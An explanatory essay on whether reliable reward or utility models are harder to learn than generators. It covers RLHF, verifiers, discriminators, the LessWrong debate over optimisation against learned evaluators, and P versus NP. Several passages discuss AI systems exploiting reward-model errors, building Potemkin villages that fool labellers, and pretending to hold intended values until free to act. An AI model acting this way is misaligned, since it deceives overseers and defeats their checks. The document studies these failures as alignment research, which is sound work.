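# Whether learning a reliable reward or utility model is harder than learning to generate actions

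## Generators, evaluators and four meanings of "harder"

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a robot controller or a chatbot that carries out tasks on the web. It has to produce candidate actions and tell good ones from bad ones. A learned system that produces candidates is a generator, and one that scores or accepts them is an evaluator. Some researchers hold that a reliable evaluator is harder to learn than a generator, and that the lack of reliable evaluators is the main obstacle to capable agents. Others think that checking an action is usually easier than producing one. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "evaluator" covers several different objects and "harder" can mean at least four things.

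### Policies, rewards and values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent is in some situation, or state. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. The policy, which is the generator here, gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function determines the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is to heat below 70°F and stop at or above it.

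The agent's objective is to maximize total reward over time. Designers usually discount future rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy's value function gives the expected discounted total for each state if the agent starts there and follows that policy.

A small example shows how much these objects differ. An agent moves left or right along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. A step left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Stepping onto square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

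| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a step left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for a step right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best action | right | right | right | right |
| Value if the agent always takes the best action | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Value if the agent flips a coin at each step | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

From square 4, the best step earns a reward of 1 immediately. From square 3, the same reward comes one step later, so it counts for 0.9. It counts for 0.9² = 0.81 from square 2 and 0.9³ = 0.729 from square 1.

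The reward function has eight entries, seven of them zero, and can be described in a sentence. The best policy can be stated in one word. The value function has four different numbers, and calculating them requires tracing the agent's moves all the way to the exit. If the corridor had a thousand squares, the reward function and the best policy would take no longer to describe, but the value function would have 999 different entries, although a short formula could generate them all in a corridor this simple. Unlike rewards, values also depend on the policy. From square 1, the coin-flipping agent's value is little more than a third of the value under the best policy. So a value function learned while an agent performs poorly becomes inaccurate as the agent improves.

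An agent that knows the reward function and the layout of the corridor can find the best policy, and one way is to use the value function. At square 3, a step right leads to a square worth 1 and a step left to a square worth 0.81, so the agent should go right. If it has the best possible value function and knows where each action leads, it can choose well in every square by comparing the next squares this way, without a separate policy.

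Watching a policy is not enough to identify the reward function, because "always go right" is also the best policy if the reward at the exit is 2, or if each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent gets out. More generally, Liu explains in the course notes *Reward Learning* that rescaling all rewards, or adding certain terms to them, can leave the best policy unchanged while changing how quickly an agent learns it.

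In decision theory, a utility function scores whole states of the world or whole futures by how desirable they are. In the corridor, the utility of an entire walk would be 0.9^(k−1) if the agent gets out on step k, and 0 if it never does. The term also has a more modest sense in machine learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies it to a score inferred from people's choices, which then stands in for the true reward function.

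### Reward models, discriminators and verifiers

The corridor comes with its reward function, but most tasks outside games do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write it. A simple attempt will often produce behaviour that scores well but is not what people wanted. People can still recognise a properly scrambled egg, and a reward model makes use of that ability. It is a learned approximation to the missing reward function, usually fitted to human comparisons.

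Discriminators are classifiers that separate members of a category from everything else. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a discriminator and a generator against each other. The generator turned random noise into images, and the discriminator output the probability that an image came from the training data and not from the generator. They likened the pair to police and counterfeiters. For any fixed generator, they proved, the best possible discriminator outputs

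D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)),

where p_data(x) and p_gen(x) are the probability densities of image x under the real data and under the generator. An image three times as likely under the data as under the generator gets a score of 0.75. If the generator reproduces the data perfectly, every image gets ½. The score is therefore relative to one particular generator, and it says how far an image gives itself away as that generator's work, which is not quite the same as how good the image is. (Programs that draw human faces later became a test case in the dispute over learned utility functions.)

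A discriminator can also serve as a reward model. Liu describes training a classifier on states where a robot has succeeded and states where it has failed, then using the classifier's output as the robot's reward.

A verifier accepts or rejects a proposed answer. Some verifiers are ordinary programs, such as one that checks the final answer to a sum against an answer key, and others are learned. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the verifier is a language model that takes a problem and a candidate solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. The training labels depended only on whether the final answer was right, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning was labeled correct. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. Generating N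 candidates and returning the one an evaluator scores highest is called best-of-N sampling.

Learned verifiers and value functions are easy to confuse because both can score a partial answer. Lambert distinguishes them by where their training targets come from. A learned verifier learns from a fixed set of answers already marked right or wrong, while a language model's value function learns from the current policy's attempts, so its targets change whenever the policy does.

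### From comparisons to a trained policy

The usual way to fit a reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose that the model gives candidate A the score r(A) and candidate B the score r(B). The formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score does not change these percentages. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

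For each pair of candidates, a person then picks one, and the reward model, commonly a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, scores both. Its error on the pair is −log P(chosen over rejected), which is 0.31 if the chosen candidate scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error. The trained model can score any candidate, although nobody gave it scores to copy. The formula treats people's choices as noisy readings of some underlying strength. Christiano and colleagues found that noise of this form was not enough, because people occasionally slip even on obvious pairs, so they added a 10% chance that the answer was random.

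With a reward model in hand, engineers train the policy against it. For a chatbot, the policy is a language model, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole reply. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Training maximises

average score − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution, in which a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β). Suppose the starting policy gives a poor reply 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time,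 and the reward model scores the good reply two points higher. With β at 1, the good reply's share rises to 45%. With β at 0.5, it rises to 86%. A reply that the starting policy never writes stays at zero probability whatever its score. So even the exact solution depends on both the generator and the evaluator, and in practice training only approximates it.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT largely reused, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Both stages followed ordinary training on roughly 10,000 example replies. Christiano and colleagues instead ran reward learning and reinforcement learning side by side and kept collecting comparisons on the policy's latest behaviour, which stopped the policy from exploiting weak spots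 in the learned reward.

Lambert describes a family of methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. Direct Preference Optimization is the best known. These methods work because the solution above can be rearranged to give the score of a reply as β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a constant for each prompt. A policy trained this way is also an evaluator, so asking whether the generator or the evaluator was harder to learn makes less obvious sense than it does when they are separate networks.

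One chatbot can involve all of these parts. The policy writes the replies. During training, a reward model scores finished replies to open-ended requests, and a verifier scores those to mathematics or coding problems. Partway through a reply, a value function predicts how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm compares that prediction with the actual reward and reinforces what went better than expected. After training, the policy can run alone, or an evaluator can pick the best of N replies. The utility function, if the term applies at all, is whatever the people giving the comparisons really wanted, and the reward model is an attempt to learn it.

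### Four ways of being harder

"Harder" can mean that a task takes more computation, even for someone who has all the relevant facts. Backgammon has short rules and a simple reward function, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but it has about 10^20 positions. Computing the exact value of each by brute force would take today's fastest machines thousands of years.

"Harder" can also mean that a task takes more data, such as labelled examples, comparisons or trial runs, before the learned system does well on new cases. A task that needs more data does not necessarily need more computation. In the corridor, trying each of the eight moves once reveals the whole reward function, and extra processing power cannot substitute for trying a move.

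Other tasks have no available ground truth, meaning that nobody can directly observe the quality the evaluator should track. A verifier for school arithmetic can use an answer key, but a reward model for chat has to rely on people's opinions. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption behind this, that the opinions reflect an unknown ground-truth reward. There is no answer key for whether a thirty-year investment plan is good either, and people's opinions of it may be worth little, in which case collecting more of them would not help.

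Finally, an evaluator can be hard to make reliable once candidates are optimised against it. As Liu writes, "rewards are optimized, not just predicted". The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy, which Razin and colleagues define as the share of pairs that it ranks in the same order as the ground truth. But accuracy on one set of pairs may not carry over to another, and training moves a policy towards replies that the model scores highly, including those it scores too highly. A model that errs on one ordinary pair in twenty could err on most of the replies that the trained policy writes. This gap between score and real quality, which opens when replies are selected for their scores, is called the Goodhart effect. Experiments on over-optimisation have measured its size.

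Accuracy also doesn't measure how quickly a policy will learn from a reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that even a reward model that ranks replies perfectly can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, if it gives almost the same score to all the replies the policy is likely to write.

Judging scrambled eggs can be easy in three of the four senses and hard in the fourth. A diner can judge a plate in one mouthful, so judging takes little computation, and a few dozen tastings would probably be enough data to learn what that diner likes. Ground truth is also available, because it is the diner's opinion, although it would not be available at the table if the question were whether the eggs will make anyone ill. Now suppose a robot cook trains to raise the score of a classifier fitted to photographs of eggs the diner enjoyed. The classifier might agree with the diner nearly every time on ordinary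 plates, but the training rewards eggs that photograph well, and a half-raw egg under a warm lamp may photograph very well. Judging becomes hard in the fourth sense when the cook optimises against the judge.

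## The argument that the utility function is the hard part

The worry about the robot cook predates reward models for chatbots. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines good values by first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recogniser into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness acts as a reward. The complex machines would also learn to predict how happy people will be, and would choose their actions by those predictions. The recogniser is a learned evaluator, and the complex machines would optimise against it for as long as they ran.

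Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that a superintelligence with a utility function of "smiles" would cover its part of the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered in 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence will also be able to build recognisers more accurate than people. Such a recogniser would be very unlikely to classify a molecular picture as a real smile, since people today can already tell the difference.

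Hibbard and Yudkowsky were talking about accuracy on different inputs. Hibbard's recogniser could beat people on every photograph anyone takes and still give its highest score to an arrangement of matter that no photographer has ever seen. Yudkowsky's objection is about what gets that highest score.

### From smiles to generated faces

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. If a description of what people want leaves out just one element, the future that best fits it may be worthless to them. If it leaves out boredom, for instance, that future might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

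In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival, Grace (2022) replied that human faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But programs that learn to draw faces do not forget the nose, and almost none of the computer-generated portraits on the website This Person Does Not Exist have blatant anatomical errors. She did once see a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that engineers could make such failures rare if they cared to. Adults who write down human values from memory can forget boredom, just as children who draw a face from memory can forget the nose. Systems that learn from many examples tend to make smaller errors.

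She writes d for the distance between the values people try to train into an AI and the values it ends up with. More data should shrink d, and d may not have to reach zero. People's values also differ from one another, so a future controlled by an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than one controlled by other people. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act, for which d could be any size.

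When the post appeared on the discussion site LessWrong that October, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied on Twitter that he was waiting for the most face-like image to look human. AI systems can evidently work out what a face is, he explained, but the image they rate as the most face-like possible does not look much like a human one. Leo Gao, whose measurements of over-optimised reward models came out the same month, developed this reply in the comments. Together with an essay by Beren Millidge, his comments supply a fairly complete argument:

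1. An agent in the open world needs a function that scores outcomes. Nobody can write that function by hand, so the agent has to learn it.
2. The agent uses the function by searching for plans that score highly.
3. Such a search finds the function's mistakes, so accuracy on typical cases is not enough.
4. Better labels do not remove all the mistakes, because people misjudge outcomes and plans too.
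5. A generator escapes this demand, because it only has to produce typical examples.

If all of this is right, the quality of generated faces is weak evidence about whether a usable utility function is achievable. Grace's critics and defenders attacked different steps of the argument, and some replies are much better than others.

### Why nobody can write the function by hand

Millidge defends the opening premise in *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, an essay he wrote at the AI-safety company Conjecture. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.) He begins with the textbook picture of a planning agent. The agent estimates the current state of the world from its sensors, uses a world model to simulate what would follow from each available plan, scores the simulated futures with a utility function, and carries out the plan with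 the highest score. The scoring takes only one line of code, but that line assumes a function that can assign a consistent utility to any state of the world, which Millidge calls a utility oracle.

His thought experiment is to try to write the oracle for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. The oracle's output is easy to specify, since it is the number of paperclips in the far future, but it is hard to say what it should take as input.

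One option is to define the utility function over the agent's observations, but then an agent meant to make paperclips gets no utility from those its cameras don't show. It would do best to stare at a heap of paperclips, and would lose utility by turning away to make more. The designers would also need to know in advance what a universe full of paperclips looks like, which they probably don't. And if the agent later adds a new kind of sensor or switches a camera off for repairs, the function no longer fits its input.

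The other option is to define the utility function over the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world. Paperclips in a closed warehouse then count, and a change of camera matters less. But the function has to refer to the agent's internal variables, and learning can reorganise those. Suppose the function reads a variable that tracks the number of paperclips. Once the agent has learned to describe the world in terms of atoms, that variable may track something else or no longer exist. Even if the agent's representation of the world eventually stabilises, its designers would have to know in advance how an agent far more intelligent than they are will represent a paperclip.

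Millidge admits that he cannot prove the task impossible. He also considers writing the function in human concepts and then translating it into the agent's variables. But if the agent learns the translation from examples, this is much the same as learning the utility function. He concludes that a practical agent will have to fit a function u_θ(x), with adjustable parameters θ, to examples of states x and their utilities.

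Board games are an exception, because their rules are fixed and a programmer can define winning exactly. Even so, a chess program cannot search every line of play to the end, so it must estimate how good unfinished positions are. The chess computer Deep Blue used a formula written by people, and the Go program AlphaGo used a learned value function. In the open world, there isn't even a definition of winning. Reinforcement learning makes this problem easy to overlook by treating the reward function as part of the environment, when in practice the engineers who design the environment supply that function.

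This premise seems right to me of most goals worth giving an agent, but it does not separate evaluators from generators.

The argument that evaluators are harder than generators has to rest on what happens after learning, because difficulty of writing by hand doesn't distinguish the two. Nobody can write a face generator or a policy for riding a bicycle by hand either.

### What search does to rare mistakes

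Jacob Cannell, who defended Grace in the comments, explained her analogy by comparing two functions. One turns random noise into realistic faces, and the other takes a predicted future and returns a score close to the one a person would give. He argued that machine learning has mastered the first, so it can probably master the second.

Gao replied that a utility function has to stay reliable when people use it to select futures, whereas a face generator only has to reproduce the range of faces in its training data. The true counterpart of a face generator would be a program that produces typical futures without evaluating how good they are.

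To use invented numbers, suppose a face generator fails once in 100,000 images, producing something like Grace's green goo. Most visitors to the website will never see a failure. Now suppose an evaluator of plans fails equally rarely. Out of a million plans, it correctly scores 999,990 at 90 or below, and gives the other ten, which are worthless, a score of 100. Someone who picks plans at random will almost never pick one of the ten, but an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan always will.

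Gao gives the example of a writer who wants to produce a really good essay. The writer needs to be able to tell robustly what a good essay is, and gains little from being able to produce any number of typical ones.

A commenter called cfoster0 thought that Soares's phrase about the most face-like image was confused. A face generator starts from random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and setting them all to zero gives the most probable starting point. With StyleGAN2-ADA, a well-known face generator, the result is an ordinary face. But Soares was asking about the face with the highest score, and this is the most probable face. (Strictly, it may not even be the most probable, because the generator stretches some regions of its input and squeezes others.) The most probable output can be very different from the highest-scoring one. Gao pointed out that the most probable essay under a language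 model is a single word, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length.

The same commenter also asked why anyone should care which image maximises a discriminator's score, since nobody generates faces by searching for that image. This is a fair defence of face generators, but it is weaker for agents, because they choose actions by how the actions score.

DaemonicSigil, another commenter, took Soares to mean the image that the discriminator scores highest, and predicted that it would look at least as inhuman as the pictures from DeepDream, an older technique that alters an image to strengthen a classifier's response. DaemonicSigil had not tested the prediction, but it is plausible because a discriminator learns to detect one generator's output, not to measure how face-like an image is. Training barely constrains the scores of images that appear neither in the training data nor in the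 generator's output. These include nearly all possible arrangements of pixels, and an unrestricted search can reach any of them.

DaemonicSigil also drew a parallel with actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic). The critic can learn from its mistakes only while people keep supplying labels. After that, further training of the actor may find policies that exploit the critic without doing well.

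Millidge's Conjecture essay describes a similar failure within a single agent, where the planner's search in effect becomes an adversarial attack on the reward model. The reward model is accurate near its training examples and erratic elsewhere. Finding a strange situation with a mistakenly high score is often easier than solving the task, so a strong search tends to return such situations. Errors in the world model can do similar damage even with a perfect utility function, since some plans look good only because the simulation is wrong.

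Millidge also describes a slower failure in agents that learn their reward model as they go. An agent that starts out badly earns almost no reward, and its reward model may come to rate every action as bad, including ones that would have worked. After a run of success, the model can instead rate bad states as good, and performance declines. Engineers can reduce these problems by making the agent explore, adding randomness to its actions, or penalising departures from an earlier policy.

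Millidge thinks the planner's exploitation of errors in the reward model matters for capability as well as safety. When this happens, he expects the agent to take incoherent actions fitted to noise in the reward model, not to pursue a coherent alien goal. The quality of the reward model therefore limits how much optimisation is useful, because a better planner would only find the noise faster.

This differs from Yudkowsky's forecast, in which the machine is very good at making smiley faces. Which of them is right depends on the kind of mistake the reward model makes. Random errors across strange situations would produce the incoherence Millidge describes. A systematic error, such as counting pictures of smiles as smiles, gives a planner a definite goal that it could pursue competently. So the limit is more convincing for optimisation towards what the designers wanted than for optimisation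 of any kind.

### Whether an agent needs the maximum

This argument assumes that the agent searches hard for high scores. Xodarap and David Johnston questioned whether anyone needs the highest possible score. On this view, a fairer comparison for the face generator is a program that turns noise into plans that people judge to have good consequences. Face generators do not break down when companies compete to make better ones, and plan generators might not either.

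Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made the related point that someone who hopes for a good relationship considers the possibilities that occur to them, and their values help them choose. They do not search for whatever would most strongly trigger their concept of a good relationship. Similarly, an image that maximally excited one person's face-detecting neurons might well look monstrous, but nobody goes looking for it. Humans are capable agents even though their evaluators would probably fail under unlimited search, so human-level capability does not seem to require an evaluator that can withstand such a search.

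Cannell offered a mechanism. Diffusion models, which produce most AI-generated pictures, learn to remove noise from images. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. In classifier guidance, a classifier judges how well the emerging picture fits a description and nudges each step towards a better fit. The result is roughly a sample from a distribution proportional to

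p(x) × p(c | x)^s,

where p(x) is the probability of image x under the generator, p(c | x) is the classifier's probability that the image fits description c, and s is the strength of the guidance. With s at 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the samples are typical images that fit the description. A picture needs a reasonable score from both models. An image that delights the classifier but never occurs in the generator's world stays very unlikely.

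The same method can produce plans. The generator learns from sequences of states and actions, and a model of how desirable each sequence is replaces the classifier. Cannell was at first unsure whether anyone had tried this, and another participant replied that people were trying it and it seemed to work.

He concluded that a discriminator that can recognise good essays does not contain enough information to write one, because it learns only where the boundary of the category lies. Getting a good essay requires sampling from the distribution of good essays, which takes the ability both to recognise and to write them. He also thought the danger came from scaling up the generator without the evaluator. He considered it fairly easy to retrain the two together, and thought a better generator often improves the results even when the discriminator stays the same.

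Gao accepted the mechanism but denied that it avoids the problem. Guidance still pushes samples towards a high score, and it limits the damage by keeping them close to the generator's distribution. This resembles RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the score is log p(c | x), the exact RLHF solution is the expression above with s = 1/β.

His objection was that this kind of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a system close to what it already does) makes the system safer by favouring typical outputs over better ones. Suppose the generator produces a familiar plan once in a hundred samples and an unprecedented plan once in a million, and the evaluator scores them at 0.5 and 1 respectively. At a guidance strength of 1, the familiar plan is 5,000 times as likely to be selected. The unprecedented plan becomes the more likely one between strengths 13 and 14. Guidance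 strong enough to select the unprecedented plan when it is brilliant will also select it when its high score is a mistake. The formula treats both cases alike, so only a better evaluator can help.

This trade-off does little harm with faces, because the best faces are fairly typical of the training images. Gao predicted that guidance would fail to produce good faces if the generator had learned from every kind of image except faces. He thought plans were closer to that case, because most good futures would look strange today. An agent that has to stay close to past plans cannot do anything very new.

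Johnston thought it extraordinary to claim that more regularisation always makes performance worse, given how machine learning normally behaves. This is a reasonable objection to the trade-off when it is stated without qualification. In the example, moderate guidance does better than either extreme whenever the unprecedented plan's score is a mistake.

Cannell answered that a generator retrained on the plans it has simulated will come to produce new kinds of plan, and that people imagine strange futures without much difficulty. But each round of retraining also changes which plans are typical for the generator. Suppose it draws samples at strength 1, learns to reproduce them perfectly, and repeats the process with the same evaluator. After k rounds its distribution is proportional to p(x) × p(c | x)^k, the same as if it had used strength k from the start. In the example above, the unprecedented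 plan becomes more probable than the familiar one in the fourteenth round. Unless the evaluator improves along the way, gaining novelty by retraining restores the pressure on it that staying typical had removed.

Cannell wants the evaluator to improve along the way, and he noted that turning up the discriminator in diffusion planning produces plans that score higher but are increasingly unrealistic. His disagreement with Gao is therefore largely about whether good labels for new kinds of plan will be available when they are needed.

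### Whether perfect labels would be enough

Gao argued that even if an army of perfect human labellers replaced the learned discriminator, optimising a neural network to please them would still go badly by default.

Even perfect labellers, in the sense of people who always report their honest judgement, can mistake a bad state of the world for a good one. If a task is difficult, it may be easier for a system to build a Potemkin village, a false front that satisfies the inspectors. Gao's condition for safety is that fooling the labellers must be at least as hard as doing the task. Labellers also can't reliably tell whether a proposed plan will lead to a good state, because they don't have a perfect model of the world.

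Ronny Fernandez, who had asked Soares for his reaction, saw a further difference between faces and values. He argued that humans recognise human faces perfectly, so their judgement is the ground truth, and if a picture looks like a face to everybody, little else can be wrong with it. Humans recognise good worlds imperfectly, so their judgement of a plan is only evidence of whether it is good. A plan can look wonderful both to people and to a model that learned from them and still be terrible.

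Cannell was more optimistic about the army of labellers, although he would not have called it ground truth. To him, ground truth would mean simulations of human brains and a full understanding of how brains evaluate things. He asked why an AI would build Potemkin villages unless it intended to deceive, which testing in a simulated world could reveal. He also saw no reason why imperfect planning should lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones, and he doubted that a superintelligence would have a world model too poor to judge its own plans.

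A system can produce a Potemkin village without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a city pays for a clean river and inspectors judge the water by its colour. A system that tries thousands of treatments and keeps the one the inspectors like best may well choose one that clears the colour but leaves the poison, because that is cheaper. Selection also matters when planning is imperfect. Even if a planner's errors are as likely to make a plan look worse as better, a search for the best-looking plan favours plans whose errors make them look better.

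Cannell's last point is stronger. A system with an excellent world model could correctly predict that the river is still poisonous, but that prediction helps only if it affects the score.

### Not learning our values and not caring about them

Yudkowsky's defenders in the LessWrong thread said they had spent years explaining a different claim, that an advanced AI will know what people value but won't care. Rob Bensinger of MIRI summarized this claim in the title of a 2013 post, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. On this reading, evidence that machines can learn human concepts was never relevant, because a superintelligence will model human values accurately for the same reason it will model chemistry accurately, and the model won't by itself give it a reason to act on those values.

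Cannell replied that this confuses two ways of learning values. In Hibbard's plan, people train a happiness recogniser before the AI reaches human-level intelligence, and the AI then uses it as its utility function. Whether this training can produce a good enough recogniser is a question about learning. An AI that learns human values later, as part of its model of the world, raises the separate question of whether it will act on them, because nothing connects that part of the model to its choices.

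Yudkowsky's writing supports both readings. In his 2008 post *Magical Categories*, he wrote that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of categories, such as "good", that no set of training examples can fully mark out. That is a claim about learning, and deep learning has weakened it, since neural networks have proved much better at picking up vague human categories than it was reasonable to expect in 2008. But in discussion of the post, he argued that an unfriendly AI would learn to predict what people approve of, and that this category naturally includes the results of bribery and deception. That category differs from what people would approve of if they knew the facts and had time to think.

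The claim that "the AI will not learn our values" means that the system contains no accurate evaluator. If instead "the AI will not care about them", its world model may contain an accurate evaluator, but the AI uses a different one to choose its actions. Only the first claim implies that a utility function is hard to learn. Gao mainly held the second, and said he had no doubt that a sufficiently powerful AI could work out human values if it wanted to.

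A system that learns from people's judgements lowers its error by predicting those judgements, mistakes included. If people sometimes call a scene happy because it looks happy on video, the evaluator that best fits their labels will recognise scenes that look happy on video. The system may have learned to tell these from scenes that really are happy, but the labels don't train it to use that distinction. Yudkowsky's defenders expected AI systems to understand goodness properly only once they were too powerful for anyone to reshape their goals, whereas Cannell thought that deep learning might supply a reasonable approximation earlier, while people could still install it.

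### Millidge's case for optimism

Millidge's Conjecture essay supplies some of the best material for the pessimists, but he was not one himself. He argued that if an agent learns its utility function with the same kind of neural network as everything else, the function should generalise to new situations about as well as the agent's other abilities. He thought GPT-3 already had a decent grasp of common-sense morality. He accepted that utilities might generalise worse than other abilities, but saw no clear evidence for it. He also argued that an agent that learned how uncertain its reward model was could avoid relying entirely on one high score. In very unfamiliar situations, it would become almost indifferent between actions, which he considered almost certainly safe.

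In a later essay, *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Millidge argued that an AI's good behaviour would carry over to new situations better than its abilities would, partly because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Soares and others had argued the opposite. People can tell that a company is badly run without being able to run one. Human writing is also full of discussion of what is good and bad, so a language model learns a great deal about values during ordinary training. Reward models are often small additions to a large language model, which suggests that most of the difficulty is not in learning the reward.

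These points mainly concern how much computation and data an evaluator needs. A small addition to a language model can require little training because the language model has already learned most of what the evaluator relies on, but this does not show how the evaluator will behave when a planner searches for its mistakes. Gao could accept all of Millidge's observations about ordinary cases and still expect the evaluator to fail on the plans it scores highest. Similarly, someone who can tell a well-run company from a badly run one may still be fooled by a company that has spent years learning to look well run.

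## Whether checking an answer is easier than finding one

Millidge's observation that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about resembles P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science that compares how much computation it takes to check an answer and to find one. People who think of evaluators as the easy part often appeal to this conjecture, but it supports their view less than they tend to assume.

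### Answers with short certificates

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on takes 23 divisions, because the smaller factor, 83, is the twenty-third prime. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two primes with 1,000 digits each. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but recovering them from their product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this.

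Another standard example is deciding whether a map of towns and roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once, which mathematicians call a Hamiltonian cycle. With 20 towns, there are about 6 × 10^16 possible orders. Some methods avoid trying them all, but the worst-case time of every known method still grows exponentially with the number of towns. Checking a proposed trip only means confirming that it lists each town once and that the 20 roads exist. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as another example, and its "law" is roughly that the easier a task is to check, the more easily AI learns it.

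Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions by how the work grows with the length n of the input. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For the map, the certificate is the round trip itself. More exactly, a question is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker V such that

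the answer for x is "yes" ⇔ V(x, c) = 1 for some certificate c whose length is at most polynomial in n.

Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker that can answer the question unaided can ignore the certificate. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some questions in NP are not in P. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that some questions have easily checked certificates but no polynomial-time algorithm. The map question would be one of them, because a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Factoring might still turn out to be easy, since nobody has shown it to be as hard as the map question. The conjecture also concerns the worst case, so most maps that come up in practice could be easy.

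P ≠ NP implies nothing about checking answers that have no short certificate. Even for the map question, only "yes" answers are known to have short certificates. Showing a round trip proves that one exists, but nobody knows a way to give a short proof for every map that has none. The question "Is this map free of round trips?" therefore belongs to co-NP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates.

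### Finished and unfinished answers

Checking an answer can also be easier than finding one when a language model generates text. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, studied a model that writes a string one token (a word, part of a word or a single symbol) at a time. The task is to produce any string that the model could have written and that satisfies a given constraint. They proved that this task can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a string satisfies the constraint.

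Their proof uses the knapsack problem. For example, the problem might be to select from the weights 4, 7, 9, 15 and 22 so that the total is 33. A string of five binary digits can record which weights are selected, so 11001 stands for 4, 7 and 22, which add up to 33. Checking a string takes one addition for each weight. But 100 weights allow about 10^30 strings, and a method that always found a valid one quickly would solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The weights must be allowed to have many digits, because there is a quick method for small ones. The language model plays almost no part in the proof, and could output each digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability.

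In another of their constructions, the task is hard because the model's behavior is not fully known. The task is to get a string with an even number of ones from a model that writes D binary digits. The model chooses all but the last digit at random, then picks the last digit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret opening sequence, when it makes the number even. Checking a string only requires counting its ones, but the only way to find the secret opening is to try openings on the model, and there are about a million of them when D is 21.

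Botta and colleagues also considered a process verifier, which checks whether an unfinished string can still be completed in a way that satisfies the constraint. Suppose the only acceptable string is 20 zeros, and the model again flips a coin for each digit. Generating whole strings until one is correct takes an average of about 21 million calls to the model. With a perfect process verifier that rejects each wrong digit immediately, the average is 40 calls.

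This may favor evaluators less than it appears to, because a perfect process verifier may require a lot of computation. In the knapsack problem, the verifier would have to determine whether a solution exists before the model had written anything, and that is NP-hard. So partial answers can be hard to check even when finished ones are easy to check.

The map has the same property. With a fast way to find out whether a round trip exists, one could cross out a road, check whether a trip still exists, and restore the road if not. After trying every road this way, the remaining roads form a trip. A perfect judge of partial work therefore needs only a simple procedure like this one to generate answers.

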